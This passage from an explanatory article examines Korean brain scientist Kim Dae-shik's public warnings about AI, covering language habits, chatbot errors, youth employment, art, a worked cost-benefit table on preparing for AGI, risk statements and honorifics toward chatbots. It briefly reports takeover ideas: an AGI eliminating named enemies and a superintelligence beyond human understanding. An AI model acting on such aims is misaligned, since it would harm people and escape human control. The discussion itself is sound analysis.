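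But a lecturer saying "delve" is different from someone talking to a friend as if prompting an AI. For the latter, Kim may have been thinking of a Guardian essay by Ada Palmer and Bruce Schneier, which *AI's Response to 'I Hate Beth!' Shows Our Language Problem* (2026) summarised twelve days before the broadcast. Palmer and Schneier argue, as a prediction rather than a finding, that language models could nudge people towards clipped, command-like phrasing because the models learn mostly from polished writing and scripted dialogue. In October, Lee Won-ji (2026), in *"AI가 말하는 줄"…챗GPT 쓰더니 직장인 말투까지 변했다* ("'I thought it was AI talking': ChatGPT has changed even the way office workers speak"), retold a Wall Street Journal report that AI's typical phrases were turning up in meetings, emails and messages. People have started to talk about a "Claude tone".

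More specifically, Kim's remarks about criticism suggest that people now tell a friend what sort of reply they want, as they would tell a chatbot. Young Koreans were already doing a version of this. Around 2023, "Are you a T?" became a popular rebuke to a friend who answered a complaint with analysis instead of sympathy. The T stands for the "thinking" type in the MBTI personality test. AI may be giving people more practice at asking for the kind of reply they already wanted.

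### Excel as mental exercise

Kim also predicted on the programme that people will use their brains less, and that in 30 years they may have to pay to learn Excel as brain exercise. Something similar has already happened in Korea with the abacus. People once learned it to get office jobs, until calculators and computers made the skill unnecessary for that work. Parents now pay for abacus classes to improve their children's concentration.

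It is less certain whether AI weakens thinking in general. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and in the first session most of them could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written. The study was small, though, and a brain naturally does less when a machine is doing the work, so the recordings don't show that it would do worse later.

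Yu Jin (2026), in *공부할 때 챗GPT 고작 10분 썼는데…집중력·끈기 모두 '뚝' 떨어졌다* ("Just ten minutes of ChatGPT while studying, and concentration and persistence both plunged"), reports on a larger experiment, with 1,222 people, in which researchers from MIT, Oxford and Berkeley gave participants AI help and then took it away. Once the AI was gone, they got far more answers wrong and gave up more readily. This is better evidence for Kim than the brain recordings, but it covers only the minutes after people lost the tool, and some participants may have given up out of annoyance. Nobody has yet followed people for years, let alone 30.

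### "Most of what AI tells you is a lie"

Kim's reply to Kim Sook's complaint about house prices is far from true in general. In 2025, journalists working with the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC checked about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent, most often with sources, and major errors of accuracy in about 20 per cent. That August, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5 made a factual error in about 5 per cent of its answers to typical ChatGPT questions when it reasoned before answering, and models have improved since then.

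Chatbots' error rates vary widely with the question. House prices change constantly and differ between apartment blocks, so a chatbot that answers from memory instead of looking them up is likely to be wrong. Chatbots also make more errors when pushed to produce many facts, because they eventually run out of good ones, as a researcher explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Most of these errors involve no intention to deceive, so "lie" is usually the wrong word.

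Still, Kim has a point that people have little protection. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims in their experiments and found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less so. Participants could hardly tell the difference, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

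### Three rules for forecasting, and an accountant

Kim's book offers three rules for guessing what work AI will leave for people: technology will keep advancing until the world ends, society and politics partly repeat themselves, and human nature does not change. When these combine, he says, events often resemble the past. He does not expect whole industries to vanish.

Accountancy is a good job to test the rules on, because spreadsheets such as Excel have already transformed it once. If technology keeps advancing, AI will do more of the bookkeeping and draft more of the tax returns every year. The history of the spreadsheet offers a precedent. By a widely quoted count from the American radio programme *Planet Money*, the United States lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeeping and accounting clerks between 1980 and 2015 but gained about 600,000 for accountants, because cheaper calculation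 led clients to ask for more of it. Human nature matters too, because a business owner facing a tax audit will still want a person to trust or to hold responsible. So accountants should survive, while the routine work that beginners do shrinks.

This forecast is sensible, but Kim's rules don't guarantee it. Someone could use the same rules to predict that accountants will disappear, by taking the carthorse as the precedent instead of the clerk. The rules also don't indicate how fast the change will come, which matters a lot to someone choosing a degree.

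What he says about beginners has some support. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear fall in total headcount. In Korea, the central bank calculated in October 2025 that people aged 15 to 29 had lost 211,000 jobs in three years, 208,000 of them in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained 209,000 jobs over the same period, mostly in the same industries. Korea's shrinking population of young people explains part of the loss, but not why nearly all of it was in highly exposed industries.

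These figures fit poorly with a claim by the philosopher Choi Jin-seok, whom Kim interviewed for the AHA series. In *Choi Jinseok, Emeritus Professor at Sogang University*, published by Asia Economy (the Korean name of The Asia Business Daily), he says the urgent danger is that people who use AI well will replace people who don't. Young Koreans use AI more than their elders do, yet they are the ones losing jobs. Employers may care more about whether workers have enough experience to check the AI's work.

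AI is already part of the work in many offices, although Choi Jin-seok also thinks Koreans have not yet made it part of their lives. Hong Kyung-min, writing for the Korean news site DigitalToday, describes a 2026 KAIST study in which knowledge workers kept diaries while they went without language models. Even a temporary break significantly disrupted their work.

### Art and human frailty

In his March 2024 column on art, Kim compares artists with the young men who went to fight in the First World War. They had read about bravery and skill, but found that success depended on how many machines their country could manufacture. He asks whether novels will go the way of plates and bowls, which he says people no longer make by hand. Potters do still make them, and charge more than factories do, so novelists may also be able to keep selling their work.

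Kim bases his case for human art on an idea from Nam June Paik, the Korean-born pioneer of video art. After reading the mathematician Norbert Wiener on automation, Paik concluded that art for people who live among machines matters more than art made with machines. Kim therefore defends human art for what it does for people, and leaves open how good machine art may become.

The biologist Choi Jae-cheon is more willing to set a limit on what AI can achieve. In the conversation that The Asia Business Daily published, he distinguishes intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from intellect, the judgement to act appropriately in context. He thinks AI can have intelligence but will struggle to reach intellect. Kim suggested that generative AI might work like an insect colony, whose members are not very clever individually but achieve astonishing things together. Choi thought it unclear whether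 AI had got that far. But people can observe whether a machine acts appropriately, and engineers can train it to do so, so a machine may one day meet his definition of intellect.

Choi also objects to how people discuss AI and work. He would hand tasks over to machines and concentrate on sharing the resulting wealth fairly. He suspects that much of the fear of AI comes from guilt over how humans have treated other animals, and he points out that nobody gave humans permission to treat them that way. But he shares Kim's worry about whether the machines will want to coexist with humans.

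The novelist Jang Kang-myung thinks people differ from AI in a way that training cannot change. In Asia Economy's *Jang Kangmyeong's Thoughts on Machines, Humans, and Stories*, he says that human stories come from the frailty of people who have bodies, feel pain and know that their time is limited. He recalls a character in a Haruki Murakami novel who turns down superhuman power because he would rather keep his weakness, a beer in summer and the sound of insects at night. Jang wants to protect such a life but does not claim that it is better than a machine's. He considers any appearance of consciousness in AI an illusion.

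Jang also doubts that an AI-written novel could deeply move readers, but he may be wrong. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery found in 2024 that ordinary readers could not reliably tell AI-written poems from those of famous poets, and on average rated the AI's poems higher. However, short poems are much easier to write than novels, and readers gave lower ratings when told a poem was by an AI. That suggests they care whether a person with something at stake wrote it, which is close to Jang's point.

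Jang disagrees with Kim most sharply about which questions to ask. In his column, Kim asks why people should go on writing if machines can do it almost instantly. Jang says that questions of the form "What if this happens?" treat the future as given, when people should first decide what future they want and then develop the technology for it. Asked how he would explain the value of frailty to an AI, he replied that he would ask why a machine that poses such questions should exist. But he also told Kim that "humanity sometimes needs to be terrified", and at the time he was preparing a book about how AI had changed professional Go, as a warning to other fields.

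## What he advises, and what effect the lectures had in Korea

Kim ends *AGI, Angel or Devil?* by arguing that it makes sense to worry about AGI even if his fears turn out to be wrong. In the closing passage, which Librairie Coréenne prints, he accepts that AGI may bring the utopia its enthusiasts promise, and says that would be good. But he argues that imagining utopia and praising AI now would not make it any better, whereas people who meet a dystopia unprepared will suffer badly.

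### A bet on the worst case

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose people who prepare lose 1 unit whatever happens. If AGI turns out badly, people who have not prepared lose 100 units, and people who have prepared lose nothing more.

| | AGI turns out well | AGI turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| People prepare | −1 | −1 |
| People do not prepare | 0 | −100 |

If the chance of a bad outcome is p, not preparing leads to an average loss of 100p, while preparing always leads to a loss of 1. Preparing is therefore the better choice whenever p is above 1 per cent. Even someone who is 95 per cent sure that AGI will turn out well should prepare, for the same reason that people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

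However, the table assumes that preparation always works. If preparation costs c and has probability q of averting a loss of L, it is worthwhile when p × q × L is greater than c, where p is the probability of the disaster. If it has only a one in ten chance of working, the threshold for p rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. If it is certain to work but costs 20, the threshold is 20 per cent. If it costs 20 and has a one in ten chance of working, it is never worthwhile, because it would save only 10 on average even if the disaster were certain.

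Kim's account of superintelligence suggests q could be low. Chickens could not have prepared for people, and he thinks people will understand an ASI no better than ants understand relativity. His best reply is an analogy with the "golden hour" in emergency medicine, the period just after a serious injury when treatment is most likely to save the patient. Kim's equivalent is the time before AGI, when people still design the machines and decide what to connect them to. But nobody knows when AGI will arrive, whereas a surgeon knows when the injury happened. This uncertainty is a good reason to start early on slow work such as legislation and safety research, but not to rush any particular decision.

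The loss from preparation could also be far greater than 1 if it delayed AI that would have cured diseases. Kim could answer that testing a model before its release would cause a much smaller loss, and that nobody has to begin with the most drastic measure. This is a fair reply, but it replaces his single choice with many separate ones. A 2 per cent risk might, for example, justify a year of safety tests but not a ten-year ban.

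Frightened people may also choose badly. A government that expects AGI to determine who rules the world may race to build it first and skip testing, and a reader who thinks the machines are bound to win may do nothing. Kim could reply that complacent people choose badly too, and his publisher says the book encourages realistic preparation rather than fear.

The weakest step in Kim's argument is his claim that imagining utopia adds nothing. If AI makes a country rich, somebody still has to decide who gets the money, and the biologist Choi Jae-cheon's wish to share that wealth fairly is a plan for the good outcome. Planning would therefore help people in the good outcome as well as the bad one, which strengthens the case for preparing but weakens Kim's reason for concentrating on the worst.

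### The petition

The petition "opposing AI development" in Sports Kyunghyang's preview best fits the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that appeared less than four months after ChatGPT. Its signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies would not stop voluntarily, but said they did not want to halt AI development in general. More than 31,000 people signed it, and Kim may be one of them. His name on the early list would be weak evidence that he signed, because pranksters had added false names, as the institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023).

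The signature anyone can confirm is on a different document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists "Dae-Shik Kim", professor of electrical engineering at KAIST, among the AI scientists who signed. The American non-profit released the statement on 30 May 2023, and a copy of the page from the next day includes his name. The center confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The one-sentence statement reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

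Signing this statement did not mean opposing AI development or even supporting a pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and went on building more powerful models. So either Kim signed both documents, or KBS, in its publicity, made the one he signed sound more radical than it was. His confirmed signature shows that he takes the risk of extinction seriously, as he does in his books, but not that he supports any particular way of preventing it.

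### Bringing up a machine

In October 2023, Kim urged the audience at a forum for women leaders in Seoul to subscribe to various AI services and start trying them, as reported in Asia Economy's *Professor Kim Dae-sik* (2023). He described AI as "like a child, a new life", and said people should bring it up as well as teach it, and give it an identity. An independent AI might become like the Terminator, he said, but its independence could instead become an identity that helps it build a better world with humans.

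This is more hopeful than his column of the following year, in which a machine searches for a self without help. It also resembles what some engineers do. Anthropic trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas and the model's own conduct improved, which is closer to upbringing than to writing rules. But a language model lacks a child's inborn readiness to form attachments to the people who look after it. Most people also have little part in the upbringing, although companies do learn from their users' ratings and conversations.

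Kim wanted women to take the lead in raising AI. He said that men had produced 70 to 80 per cent of the data AI learns from, which makes it rather masculine, and that if AI took over the Earth, men would fight it and lose. He gave no source for the figure, and the rest of his argument relies on stereotypes about how men and women behave. He was speaking to women leaders about their opportunities, which may have encouraged him to argue this.

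His advice about work was more practical. He said a football coach would lose to any of the players one-on-one but can direct all eleven because of experience. People will likewise lose to machines at producing things, so he advised them to direct the machines and choose among the results, which takes enough expertise to check them. He expected a "superstar economy" in which the best people in each field get more work, and thought teenagers were the most vulnerable. Most coaches used to be players, though, and he did not address how the next generation would get the experience to direct AI if it takes the work that beginners do.

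### Coexistence, and who should do what

By 2025 Kim's advice had become "coexistence". According to the publisher's account of *AGI, Angel or Devil?*, this begins with "political imagination" and "ethical judgment", so that people can understand and control technology. It was Choi Jae-cheon, not Kim, who said "I think coexistence is the answer", in the interview book.

Kim gives few instructions for achieving coexistence. In the published extracts, he proposes no law, no duty for AI companies and no research priority for scientists. The pause letter's signatories were much more specific, asking for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of very large computing facilities, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess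 and reduce the risks. People can argue about what such measures cost and whether they work, but without a specific measure to consider, nobody can replace the invented numbers in the table with real ones.

### Honorifics for a chatbot

Kim's most specific advice to the public was to use honorifics with AI. An reported that Kim expressed regret on KBS2 for giving this half-serious tip. The joke is that if a conquering AI spares only the people who were polite to it, Kim's own chances get worse with every viewer who follows his advice.

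Korean verb forms show the speaker's social relationship to the listener, so being polite involves more than adding a word like "please". In Asia Economy's *'Language Explorer' Shin Ji-young, Professor at Korea University*, the linguist Shin Ji-young told Kim that written Korean has neutral forms, but that conversation leads people to establish a hierarchy at once. She said those who use familiar speech with AI tend to see it as a tool or a comfortable companion, while those who use honorifics tend to treat it as a formal partner. A Korean who follows Kim's advice may therefore seem to be granting a machine a rank.

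Koreans sometimes use honorifics for objects. Shin mentions café staff who use an honorific verb to announce that an Americano has come out. The politeness is meant for the customer, whereas a person who is polite to a chatbot has nobody else present to honour.

There are better reasons to be polite to AI than surviving a takeover. Polite questions are more likely to get detailed answers, according to Asia Economy's *AI Has No Emotions... Only Mimics Human Conversation Patterns*, though for purely mathematical reasons and not because the machine is grateful. Shin worries that people who get used to ordering AI about may unconsciously start talking to each other that way, which fits Kim's remark about young people who talk to friends as if writing prompts.

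### Joking about the elimination list

Kim also joked that he would be first on AGI's elimination list, which made good television. KBS built its publicity around the joke and told viewers to tune in to learn why the model Hong Jin-kyung might be a top target too. Hong responded that AI was "the scariest thing in the world". A plain lecture on extinction would probably not have reached the same viewers.

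But the joke changes the warning. In Kim's serious argument, a machine harms people because it wants something else and has the power to get it. In the joke, it holds a grudge against named enemies, which implies that people who signed nothing are fairly safe. If the petition was the extinction statement, those enemies would also include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The joke also suggests nothing useful that viewers could do about the danger.

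Psychologists Robin Nabi and colleagues reported a similar trade-off in *All Joking Aside* (2007). People argued less with a humorous message about a social issue but were also more likely to dismiss it as just a joke. The researchers saw signs that the message could become more persuasive later, once people had forgotten how they heard it.

### Reach and influence

Kim clearly gets attention. National television invites him, newspapers report what he says there, and a bookseller uses his preface to sell a book by Henry Kissinger. Reliable figures for his audience and sales are hard to find, and they would be hard to interpret because the KBS2 episode's rating would include everyone who watches each week for the regular cast, and a sales ranking would count readers who bought his book and disagreed with it.

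There is no good evidence that Kim has changed many people's minds about AI. To show that, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after a lecture and compare them with a group who had watched something else. They have done this for persuasive chatbots, but apparently not for Kim. The Pew Research Center found in spring 2025 that only 16 per cent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 per cent of Americans. Two years of Kim's warnings had not produced widespread alarm, though Koreans might have worried even less without him.

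The effect of Kim's lectures would be hard to isolate because Koreans hear about AI from many similar people. Like Kim, Jang Dong-seon is a brain scientist with a doctorate from a Max Planck institute in Germany and has appeared on *You Quiz on the Block*. Jang is due to give a 90-minute talk on the future of the AI age to 350 residents of a Seoul district on 7 December 2026, according to Park Jong-il (2026), in *뇌과학자가 바라보는 인공지능 시대 미래?* ("The future of the AI age, as a brain scientist sees it?").

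No public evidence connects Kim with Korean AI policy either. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, eight months before *AGI, Angel or Devil?* came out, so the book cannot have prompted it. Officials could also get such warnings directly from abroad. Slides from the country's AI safety institute, Korea AISI (2025), quote the pause letter's appeal to enjoy "a long AI summer".

Published criticism of Kim by name also seems scarce, apart from the disagreements that he, to his credit, prints in his own interviews. Few specialists therefore seem to have tested his arguments in public. They may agree with him, or they may see no need to respond to claims made on a comedy show.

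The influence of Kim's advice to use honorifics with AI is hard to trace, even though the behaviour is visible, because many people were polite to chatbots anyway. In an informal online survey described in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*, nearly half of respondents said they were often polite to it, and only about 16 per cent said they just gave orders. On the social network Hollo, hongminhee makes almost the same joke as Kim, without mentioning him, about using honorifics in the hope of a pardon when AI takes over, then says the real reason is not wanting to get used to speaking to anyone in a commanding tone.
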